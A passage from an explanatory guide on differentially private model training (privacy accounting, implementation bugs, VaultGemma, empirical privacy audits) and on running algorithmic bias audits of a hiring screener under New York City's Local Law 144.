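using whichever λ makes ε smallest. For the company's run, α(λ) is about 0.032 · λ(λ + 1). With δ = 0.00001 and λ = 19, the formula gives 0.64 + 0.61 = 1.25. Abadi and colleagues worked out the same case more precisely and got 1.26.

| Accounting method | ε for the same run, at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| Adding up every step | About 220 |
| Strong composition theorem, the best earlier general method | 9.34 |
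| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Privacy loss distribution, a newer method | About 0.95 |

The two middle figures come from Abadi and colleagues, and the other two are approximate calculations for these settings. The newer method tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. All four rows describe the same model with the same noise, so a lower ε here reflects a better proof and doesn't make the model safer. Comparing two models by their ε can mislead if their developers used different kinds of accounting.

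For moderate noise, ε is roughly proportional to q√T/σ, so training for four times as many steps about doubles ε. Abadi and colleagues report an ε of 2.55 for 40,000 steps.

The company still has to lower δ. It has 100,000 records, so δ = 0.00001 is exactly 1/N, which is slightly too large. At δ = 0.000001, the moments accountant gives an ε of about 1.4.

Much of this saving depends on the random batches. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) explains that a record affects only the rounds in which it is drawn. In the company's run, the program uses each application about 100 times, and an attacker doesn't know which of the 10,000 noisy updates used it. If the program went through the data in a fixed order, it would still use each application 100 times, but an attacker who knew the order would know which updates to examine. A formula in *Scalable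 DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives ε of about 13.2 for a fixed order, compared with 0.95 for random batches.

### Why private training needs large batches or few parameters

Suppose the company's model has a million parameters. The noise in each coordinate of the summed gradient has standard deviation 4, so the norm of the noise over all coordinates is about 4 × √1,000,000 = 4,000. Dividing by the batch size of 1,000 reduces this to about 4. Each clipped gradient has a norm of at most 1, so their average does too. The noise in each update is therefore at least four times as large as the averaged gradient.

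The model can still learn because the noise points in a new random direction at every step, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next. After 10,000 steps, the noise adds up to a norm of about 4 × √10,000 = 400, and the gradients could add up to as much as 10,000. In practice they add up to much less, because gradients from different applications point in different directions. If the average gradient had a norm of only 0.02, the gradients would add up to at most 200, half the norm of the noise.

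Larger batches reduce the noise in the average. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that learning depends mainly on the *noise-batch ratio*, the standard deviation of the noise after averaging. With C = 1, this ratio is σ/B, or 0.004 for the company.

Very small batches work badly. Suppose the company used batches of 10 and the same number of steps, and lowered σ to 0.5 to compensate. The averaged noise would have a norm of 0.5 × 1,000 / 10 = 50. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates an ε just under 1.96 at δ = 0.000001 for a run with this sampling rate, noise and length. The small-batch run would therefore have more than ten times as much noise and a weaker guarantee, although it would use only a hundredth of the computing.

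However, larger batches weaken the privacy guarantee if σ and the amount of data stay the same. With batches of 10,000 and σ still at 4, the norm of the noise would fall to 0.4, but q would rise to 0.1 and ε would increase more than tenfold. If the company had a million applications, it could use batches of 10,000 and keep q at 0.01, which would give the lower noise with the same ε. Private training therefore favours organisations with a lot of data. McKenna and colleagues found that extra computing sometimes hardly improves a private model unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε.

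The other option is to train fewer parameters. The norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters trained, so with 10,000 it would be 0.4 instead of 4. Abadi and colleagues trained some layers of an image network on a dataset they treated as public, froze those layers, and trained only the rest privately. The company could likewise freeze most of its downloaded language model, though the guarantee would cover only the applications.

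McKenna and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and estimated that the best size for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without. But the smallest model is not always best. Abadi and colleagues found that widening a small network did not reduce its accuracy, and suggested that larger networks may tolerate noise better. One possible reason is that most of the extra noise lies in directions that may hardly affect the model's answers. In the direction of the gradient, the company's noise has a standard deviation of only 0.004, however many parameters the model has.

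### Shuffling the data

Most training software shuffles the data and then works through it in equal-sized batches, but the accounting assumes that the program draws each batch independently, as in step 1. Abadi and colleagues noted in their original paper that they shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent draws to simplify the analysis, and many developers did the same.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* shows that shuffling the data can give much weaker privacy than the usual accounting indicates. With σ = 0.5, the usual accounting gives ε below 1.96, but the true figure with shuffling is above 10.99. With σ = 1.3, the figures are 0.031 and 0.26. Shuffling reveals more because each record appears exactly once in every pass, so an attacker who knows all the other records can narrow down where the target is by ruling out batches that don't contain it.

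If the company shuffles, it can safely report 13.2, the figure for a fixed order, because shuffling never raises that figure and may lower it.

Developers shuffle because independent draws produce batches of varying size, which some hardware handles badly, and because picking random records from a very large dataset is slow. *Scalable DP-SGD* describes a practical way to use independent draws. The developer sets a maximum batch size, fills smaller batches with dummy examples that have no effect, and drops a few examples from any batch that is too big. The accounting includes a small correction for the dropped examples. Google used this method for VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, and the padding took up less than 2% of each batch. Even so, *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes leading programs that shuffle but report guarantees for independent draws, and *Revisiting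 the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that shuffling remains the preferred method in many large-scale programs.

### Clipping in the wrong place

Clipping the batch average is the crudest version of this mistake. A less obvious one comes from the loss function. Many programs average the loss over the batch, so each example's gradient arrives already divided by B. Compare a correct and a faulty formula, which *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) sets side by side:

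- Correct: (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise
- Faulty: Σ clip(gᵢ/B) + noise

In the correct version, one example contributes at most C/B, and the developer sets the noise to match. The faulty version lets an example contribute up to C, which is 1,000 times as much in the company's run. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) found an error of this kind in the code for a published training method and notes that other programs had very similar errors.

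A third version saves memory by splitting the batch into small groups and clipping the average gradient of each group. One example can reverse the direction of a group's average, so the sensitivity is 2C, not C. *DP-Auditorium* (2023) describes using C here as a frequent accounting error. The error has the same effect as halving σ, which would roughly double the company's ε.

### Letting the size of the dataset leak

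Step 6 is harmless if the developer fixed B in advance, because calculations that don't use the private data cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. But some software calculates B from the number of records, which changes when someone joins or leaves the dataset.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that recent versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, divide by qN rounded down. Removing one of the company's 100,000 applications therefore lowers the divisor from 1,000 to 999 and makes the noise in every update 0.1% larger. A model with a million parameters gives an attacker a million samples of the noise at each step, so someone who could see a few dozen updates could tell whether the application had been removed.

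Wang and colleagues also tested the code of four published methods that divide in similar ways, and all four leaked more than the usual accounting allows. Their tests used small datasets and examined single steps, so they do not show how much a finished model would reveal. Developers can avoid the extra leakage by choosing the divisor and the sampling rate beforehand and entering them as fixed numbers.

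### Tuning without counting it

Developers usually train a model several times with different settings and keep the best version. Every trial uses the private data, and the choice between them depends on it. If the company did a full run for each of 20 learning rates and counted every run, the moments accountant would give an ε of about 6, not 1.26. Abadi and colleagues mention a theorem that gives a smaller total when the developer releases only the best model, but the trials still add some privacy loss.

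The company could avoid most of this privacy loss by tuning on public or invented résumés. It should be equally careful when using the median gradient norm to set the clipping norm, because that median is a statistic about the applicants. It should also fix the number of steps before training, as Abadi and colleagues did, because some methods of choosing it during training have weaknesses.

### Finding mistakes in the code

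These faults are easy to miss because the model trains normally and the program still prints an ε. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations, even though they stopped at the first fault in each program. One program removed extreme values from the data but then mistakenly computed its result from the original data. In another, the amount of noise could become zero. The Opacus divisor fault was still there more than two years after someone had reported it.

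One audit tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, using the same random results both times. Any step that should not depend on the private data should then be identical in both runs. The tool also checks whether the inputs to the noise step differ by more than the program's stated sensitivity. It points to the faulty line and runs quickly enough for a developer to repeat the test whenever the code changes.

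A developer can also test a whole training run. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) add artificial examples called *canaries* to the data and measure how strongly each one shows up in the noisy updates. They compare these measurements with those for canaries they left out, and calculate the smallest ε that could explain the difference. To see whether this method would catch real mistakes, they planted three errors in a program that claimed ε = 8.

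| Error | True ε | Lowest ε consistent with the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping norm | 21.98 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as the accounting assumed | 12.12 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate the accounting assumed | 18.88 | 16.16 |

The test caught all three errors, because each result was above 8. An older test of the same type returned values between 4.3 and 5.6 for the faulty programs and caught none of them. So a test can prove a guarantee is false, but a program that passes may still be faulty. The company should also check that the batch size, noise, clipping norm and number of steps in its training log match the numbers it gave the accountant. This check takes a few minutes and would have exposed all three errors.

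## Judging a differential privacy guarantee and its price

A developer who has trained a model with DP-SGD can state an ε, a δ and a privacy unit. Converting these into limits on what an attacker can do makes them easier to judge.

### What ε means for an attacker

In membership inference, the *true-positive rate* is the chance that the attacker says yes when the record was in the training data. The *false-positive rate* is the chance of a yes when it was not. Both are probabilities of the same event, a model that makes the attacker say yes, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them directly:

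true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

The table gives the highest possible true-positive rate, leaving out δ.

| ε | If the attacker accepts 1% false positives | If the attacker accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.074% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 30% |

If 100 people on a list of 10,000 applied for a job at the company with the résumé screener, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives will wrongly name about 99 of the others. With ε = 2, the attacker will correctly name at most about seven applicants, so nearly everyone named will not have applied. With ε = 8, the guarantee allows the attacker to find practically all 100.

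These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall well short of them, so it is hard to say which values of ε are acceptable. The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), written for NIST, calls an ε of 1 or less a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that the higher ones do not always protect people in practice.

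### Why the privacy unit matters as much as ε

Near and Darais think the privacy unit is in many ways more important than ε. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, and one customer buys 610 of them. If the unit is one purchase, the guarantee hides whether the customer bought 610 or 611. An attacker who knows everyone else's purchases may still be able to tell whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the unit is one customer, the guarantee hides that too.

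There is a standard formula for people who contribute several units. If each unit has a guarantee of ε and δ, a group of k units has one of

kε and k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ.

The résumé company's training run had an ε of about 1.4 at δ = 0.000001 for one application. At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker could detect an application at most 4.1% of the time. For a woman who applied four times, the formula gives ε = 5.6 and δ of about 0.00027, which puts no useful limit on how often an attacker could detect that she applied at all. The company could fix this by keeping only each applicant's latest application. If it kept up to three, it would have to add more noise to keep each person's ε at about 1.4.

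The right unit to protect can be larger or smaller than a single person. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that statistics about families may call for protecting whole households. A dataset of web links that Facebook released protects single actions on the site, because protecting everything a user did can make the data much less useful.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model. Google used differential privacy throughout its pretraining, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10^−10. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

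Training VaultGemma took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in an average batch. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per update. The large batches kept the noise small. By the calculation used earlier for the résumé company, the noise in each averaged update had a norm of about 0.04, compared with 4 for the company, although VaultGemma has a thousand times as many parameters as the company's model.

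The guarantee's weak point is its privacy unit, which is a sequence of text rather than a person. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so one person's writing can fill many units. Someone whose text fills ten sequences, perhaps 7,500 words, has a guarantee of only ε = 20 and δ of about 0.07. Since e^20 is about 485 million, this rules out almost nothing. The formula behind these figures is pessimistic, and accounting designed for groups of sequences would probably give better ones. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit, so even a short text by someone who wrote nothing else could have an ε of 14. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, acknowledges that protecting whole users would be better where a developer can match data to users.

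### What the privacy cost in accuracy

The technical report, *VaultGemma*, compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, its ordinary counterpart, and with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the sensible next sentence) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
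| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This is slightly generous, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and still scores clearly higher than Google's private model on HellaSwag.

The loss is greatest on trivia, which makes sense because many trivia answers appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a few documents. The model fills these gaps with unsupported claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopaedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3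 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was trained before Wikipedia's articles on these topics appeared, whereas VaultGemma had probably seen them.

Private fine-tuning had a similar effect on new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. When it wrote about recent AI products, 37.7% of its claims were accurate after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 seems to have taught it nothing new, though it did not noticeably damage what the model had already learned. Language models are usually measured by how well they predict text, but this did not reveal the problem, because the private models often predicted text better while getting more facts wrong. A developer who trains privately should therefore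 test factual accuracy separately.

In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorisation when Google ran the 50-token test described earlier on about a million training samples, looking for both exact and near copies. By the rule of three, which applies when a test finds no cases, the true rate is probably below about three in a million for this kind of prompt.

### Why private models are small

The scaling laws of McKenna and colleagues are formulas that predict a private model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio. They imply that, with 10^22 training operations, the best private model has about a hundred million parameters, compared with about ten billion for the best ordinary model. Private training with ε between 1 and 10 usually needs between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens of text per parameter, compared with about 20 in ordinary training. (VaultGemma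 used about 53,000, counting repeated passes through the data.) In the cases McKenna and colleagues compared, choosing these settings well reduced the computing needed by a factor of between 5 and 100.

With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, extra computing hardly helps beyond about 10^20 operations, and the best model size at that point is 114 million parameters. Weakening the guarantee to ε = 1,000 leaves no meaningful protection against membership inference, yet training still behaves more like training at ε = 1 than like non-private training.

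McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10^23 operations, assuming each person contributes one sequence. Google reached ε = 2 at that size partly because its guarantee covers each sequence rather than each person. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, more than the number of people alive. Guaranteeing the same ε for each person would have required more noise.

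The scaling laws come from models that fill in missing words, all smaller than VaultGemma, so they might not have held for it. Google used a modified version to plan VaultGemma's training, and the final error was within 1% of the prediction. Nobody appears to have released a larger open model with private pretraining since. Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their example in September 2026.

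### Checking a claim with NIST's guidelines

NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines are meant for people who have to judge other people's privacy claims, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could ever identify a person in a database.

The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a small ε at the top gives little protection if the code is wrong or anyone can open the raw data. The table applies the main layers from the 2023 draft to VaultGemma.

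| Layer | What to ask | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy parameters | What are ε and δ? | At most 2 and 1.1 × 10^−10 |
| Privacy unit | Does it cover everything about one person? | No, only one sequence |
| Algorithm and correctness | Does the code do what the proof assumes? | The program draws batches at random, as the accounting requires, and uses Google's JAX-Privacy library |
| Threat model and access | Who will hold the model, and who can see the raw data? | Anyone can download the model, and the guarantee allows for that; it does not cover the raw data |
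| Data collection | What did the developer gather in the first place? | Web pages, code and science articles, after filtering out some personal information |

Checking each layer can reveal parts that the guarantee does not cover. VaultGemma, for instance, uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as earlier Gemma models, and Google built that tokenizer without differential privacy. The tokenizer probably leaks very little, since it is mostly a list of common word pieces.

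The draft also warns that two values of ε are comparable only if δ and the privacy unit are the same. Many developers calculate privacy in another form and convert the result to ε and δ, which lets them choose δ. One guarantee in the draft can be stated as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10^−20. A vendor who reports only the first ε makes the product look three times as private. A buyer should ask for the original parameters and convert them again with a smaller δ.

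Near and Darais also sensibly advise developers to use well-tested libraries rather than write their own code, though Cebere and colleagues found faults in widely used libraries too. Near and Darais describe their draft guidelines as a first step towards standards and certification. Because the guidelines are not themselves a standard that a product can pass, a vendor's claim to be "NIST-certified" for differential privacy should make a buyer suspicious.

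### Testing a claim by attacking the model

An *empirical privacy audit* uses the attacker's inequality in reverse. The auditor attacks the training method, measures both rates, and calculates

ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate].

If the result is higher than the developer's ε, the claim is false.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues at Google tested a method called Backpropagation Clipping. It had reached 98.9% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits with a stated ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the best earlier result. They took one picture of a digit, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner to make it stand out. Then they trained 100,000 models with this picture in the data and 100,000 without it. In their attack, they guessed that a model had been trained on the picture whenever its loss on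 the picture was below 2.64.

The attack returned this result for 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second. After a generous allowance for chance, the true-positive rate was at least 4.49% and the false-positive rate at most 0.274%. The ratio is about 16, so ε is at least 2.79, more than ten times the stated value. The team chose the picture and the loss threshold using separate models, which it then discarded, because choosing them on the final 200,000 would have exaggerated the result. The team also notes that 1,000 models, which take about eight hours to train on one processor, would have been enough to disprove the claim with 99% confidence.

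The cause was the batch-size error described earlier, which had made the noise far too small. Two of the method's designers were Joseph Near and David Darais, who wrote NIST's draft, so experts can make this mistake too. The designers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Accuracy far above what others have achieved at the same ε is a reason to run an audit.

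How much an audit can detect depends on its method of analysis and the number of models it uses. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* examines a faulty program with a claimed ε of 1.27. An older method missed the fault even when the true ε was 2.17, while a newer one detected it at 1.57. If an attack makes no false positives on 1,000 models, the auditor can conclude only that the false positive rate is below about 0.3%. Even a perfect attack then proves only that ε is at least 5.8, so an audit of this size and type cannot disprove a claim of ε = 8.

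### Cheaper measures

Private training takes a lot of computing and lowers accuracy, so a developer may ask whether a simpler method would be enough. Noor, Lyu and Jiang tested this on four small models in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They inserted each of 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times. Then they gave the model the words that preceded each address or number and checked whether it produced the rest.

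Repetition greatly increased leakage. A separate test of Gemma 2 used the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition. The model leaked none of them when they appeared once in the training data, 36% when they appeared five times and 90% when they appeared ten times. Removing duplicates is therefore an effective first step that takes little effort. But a program that looks for copied documents will miss one phone number that appears in fifty different letters, and removing duplicates puts no limit on membership inference.

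Another option is to clip each gradient, as in DP-SGD, but add no noise. The table shows how many secrets Noor and colleagues recovered. The last column gives accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Copies of each secret | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Differential privacy, ε = 5 | Accuracy, clipping only → private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
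| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% | 80.7% → 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% | 86.3% → 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 78.3% → 58.0% |
| VaultGemma | 50 | 45.8% | About 45% | 0% | 63.9% → 32.4% |

Clipping barely reduced accuracy and helped two of the models a good deal, but it did nothing for VaultGemma and seems to have made Gemma 3 worse, so a developer can't rely on it without testing.

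Differential privacy stopped every extraction, even where the formal guarantee was useless. The guarantee treated each copy of a secret as a separate unit, so a secret with 50 copies had an ε of 250. The extractions may have failed partly because the private models learned very little. VaultGemma scored 32.4%, which is no better than guessing. Noor and colleagues trained every version in batches of 64, which is far too small for good private training, so a developer using larger batches should lose less accuracy. It is unclear whether the secrets would stay as safe in a model that learned more.

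They also tried to use membership inference scores to predict which secrets a language model would reveal. Given one secret that the model revealed and one that it did not, the scores ranked the pair correctly only 54% to 69% of the time. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will repeat phone numbers therefore has to try to extract some.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Even a correct guarantee with a small ε leaves out several things that people may expect it to include:

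- Facts that appear in many records. As Google explains, VaultGemma can learn something that many sequences mention. In the résumé company's data, a referee whom 50 applicants name has an ε of 70, even if each applicant has only 1.4.
- Inferences from general patterns. Near and Darais give the made-up finding that most people called Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can apply it to a Joe who was never in the data. In the same way, the company's model could learn that a certain kind of career gap usually means illness and use this against a new applicant.
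- Data that people supply when they use the model. If a recruiter pastes in a résumé, or the system looks one up in a database, nothing about the training prevents the model from repeating it.
- Harmful or false answers. A private model can still learn dangerous instructions that appear in many documents, and it may make more factual errors than an ordinary one.
- Data from a stage of training that was not private. Private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected, and the reverse is also true. VaultGemma's private pretraining did not stop it from revealing nearly half the secrets that appeared 50 times in ordinary fine-tuning.
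- The original records. A thief who copies the training data has no need to attack the model. Ordinary statistics that the developer publishes from the same data carry their own risks too.

### Who uses differential privacy

Most of the well-documented uses of differential privacy are for statistics, not AI models. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists many of them with their parameters. One set of daily Google statistics uses ε = 0.44 for each measurement, and a user can contribute to six measurements a day, for a daily total of ε = 2.64. The privacy unit is one user's data for one day, so the total for someone who contributes every day for a month could reach about 79 by simple addition. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which reports how people travel around cities, uses ε = 2 for each user's data for one week.

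The main AI example in everyday use is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Google uses differential privacy to train the models that suggest the next word, and ε varies by language. Differential privacy suits these models because they can be small, the keyboard has very many users, and a good suggestion depends more on common phrases than on rare facts. A general chatbot needs rare facts and a much larger model, the two things private training currently handles worst.

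## Running an algorithmic audit with software tools

Adversarial training and differential privacy can both work perfectly in a model that treats one group of people worse than another. To find out whether it does, someone has to measure its decisions. How far anyone can trust the result depends heavily on the auditor's access and independence, but the basic steps are the same for any auditor:

1. Fix the system and the standard. The auditor records the version of the model, the cut-off score and anything else that affects the decision, such as the résumé company's PDF conversion. The standard should be in writing before anyone sees results, because an auditor who picks it afterwards can usually find one that the system meets.
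2. Obtain the data. A bias audit needs the system's decisions and each person's group. The résumé company should therefore store applicants' sex and race separately from the training data and not simply delete them.
3. Choose the measures. Different measures can give opposite answers about the same decisions.
4. Compute each measure with its margin of error.
5. Look for the causes of any difference.
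6. Report the method, the numbers and whatever the audit left out, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the model, the cut-off or the mix of applicants changes.

Some auditors now use language models for step 6, and they should check every citation the model produces. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. In one test, Yoo secretly gave the model technical evidence from a different passage. Reviewers judged 39 of the 60 reports largely correct about the policy even though they seriously misused the evidence, and only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only the conclusions would have missed the misuse. A larger model might do better.

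### A bias audit by New York City's rule

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group) for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two.

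Suppose the résumé screener passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

US employment practice has a rough benchmark for this number, the *four-fifths rule*. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of the New York audits, explains that a ratio below 0.8 attracts regulators' scrutiny and the employer then has to justify its method. A ratio above 0.8 creates a presumption in the employer's favour but doesn't rule out a discrimination claim. Critics call the figure arbitrary. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that applies it, has been preparing to rescind its guidelines on the subject, with final action planned for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio at all, and an employer may keep using a tool that scores 0.75.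 (Enforcement has also been weak: a state audit called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.)

### How certain the ratio is

The 2,000 applicants are a sample of all the people the tool might assess, so some of the gap could be luck. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

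√(1/150 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.098.

The 95% interval runs from 0.75 · e^(−1.96 × 0.098) to 0.75 · e^(1.96 × 0.098), or about 0.62 to 0.91. It excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation and the auditor can report that the tool tends to pass women less often. But the interval includes 0.8, so the auditor can't conclude that the tool's underlying ratio is below four-fifths, even though this year's ratio was. At the same selection rates, the auditor would need about 8,900 applicants of each sex to bring the upper limit below 0.8.

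Suppose there were a tenth as many applicants, and the tool passed 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women. The ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval would now be about 0.41 to 1.38. The tool might pass women less than half as often as men, or it might pass them more often. The auditor can conclude only that the sample is too small, and an employer who presented this result as evidence that the tool doesn't discriminate would be misleading people.

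The city's rule requires employers to publish the number of applicants and the rate for each group, so anyone can calculate an interval, though the rule doesn't require one.

Small groups make the problem worse. DCWP's worked example has 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race, and only one combination, Native American women, has an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave groups that make up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, as long as the summary explains why and still gives their numbers. That is reasonable for a single audit, since data on 17 people can't prove much, but if every auditor does it, nobody will find out how these tools treat small groups. Pooling data from several employers would help, and the rule allows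 it.

The denominator is also a source of error. The more small groups there are, the more likely one of them is to have a very high selection rate by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio.

### Scores and cut-offs

For a tool that produces scores, the rule uses a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This rate can miss a gap at the cutoff recruiters actually use. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 men and 500 of the 1,000 women score above the median, but recruiters look only at the top 350 applicants, who are 200 men and 150 women. The impact ratio is 1.00 by scoring rate but 0.75 by selection rate, so the résumé company should calculate both.

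The rule takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC. In December 2026 the commission voted to end those reports, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), so the city may have to write the categories into its own rule.

### Looking for causes

An impact ratio doesn't show where a gap comes from. Suppose the company was hiring for two jobs, and the screener passed 30% of applicants for one and 10% for the other, whatever their sex.

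| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Job with a 30% pass rate | 150 of 500 | 75 of 250 |
| Job with a 10% pass rate | 50 of 500 | 75 of 750 |
| Total | 200 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |

The overall ratio is 0.75 even though the screener treated men and women alike within each job. The company might still ask why so few women applied for the first job, but retraining the model would not fix that. A real gap in one job can also disappear in the total. Pooling data from several employers carries the same risk, because one employer's bad result may be hidden by the others' good ones.

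If the gap remains within each job, the auditor can change one detail of a résumé at a time and score it again. A large drop in the score when the auditor adds a two-year career break, for instance, would suggest that the model penalises people who took time off to raise children.

### Fairness measures and why they conflict

The impact ratio is a *selection-rate measure*, which compares how often the model passes people in each group, whether or not they are qualified. *Error-rate measures* compare the share of each group's qualified people that the model passes (the true-positive rate) and the share of its unqualified people that the model passes (the false-positive rate). *Calibration measures* compare how likely people with a given score are to be qualified in each group. If a model is calibrated for both men and women, about 70% of the men and about 70% of the women who score 0.7 are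 qualified. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is the *predictive value*, the share of the people passed who are qualified.

These usually can't all be equal across groups, though each sounds like something a fair model should have, because the *base rate*, the share of each group that is qualified, usually differs. Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified in A and 20 in B. The table shows one set of decisions for group A and three possible ones for group B.

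| | Group A | B, same predictive value | B, same error rates | B, same selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People passed | 50 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| Qualified people passed | 40 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 37.5% |
| B's impact ratio | – | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Each version for group B matches group A on one measure and differs on another. Even in the last column, which assumes that the model passes every qualified person in group B, 30 of the 50 people it passes are unqualified.

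Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 that this follows from a simple identity. With b for the base rate and v for the predictive value,

false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) · (1 − v)/v · true-positive rate.

Suppose two groups have the same true-positive rate and the same precision v (the share of people passed by the model who are qualified), but different base rates b (the share of the whole group who are qualified). Their false-positive rates must then differ, unless the model produces no false positives or passes nobody who is qualified.

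In the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. If a model is calibrated, the scores in each of the two groups above add up to the number of qualified people in that group. Suppose qualified people have the same average score, s, in both groups, and unqualified people have the same average score, t. Then 50s + 50t = 50 in group A and 20s + 80t = 20 in group B. The only solution is s = 1 and t = 0, which means perfect prediction. A model that makes any mistakes cannot meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal.

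These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The program's developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that ProPublica's audit revealed systemic racial bias. That is a fair reading if error rates are the right standard, but there is no mathematical way to decide whether they are.

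An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice. The available data limits the options. Calculating selection rates requires only the decisions and each person's group, while error rates and calibration also require knowing who was really qualified. The résumé company never learns how the people it rejected would have done. If it treats its recruiters' past decisions as correct, a model that copies the recruiters' prejudices will appear to make no errors.

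### What bias-audit software does

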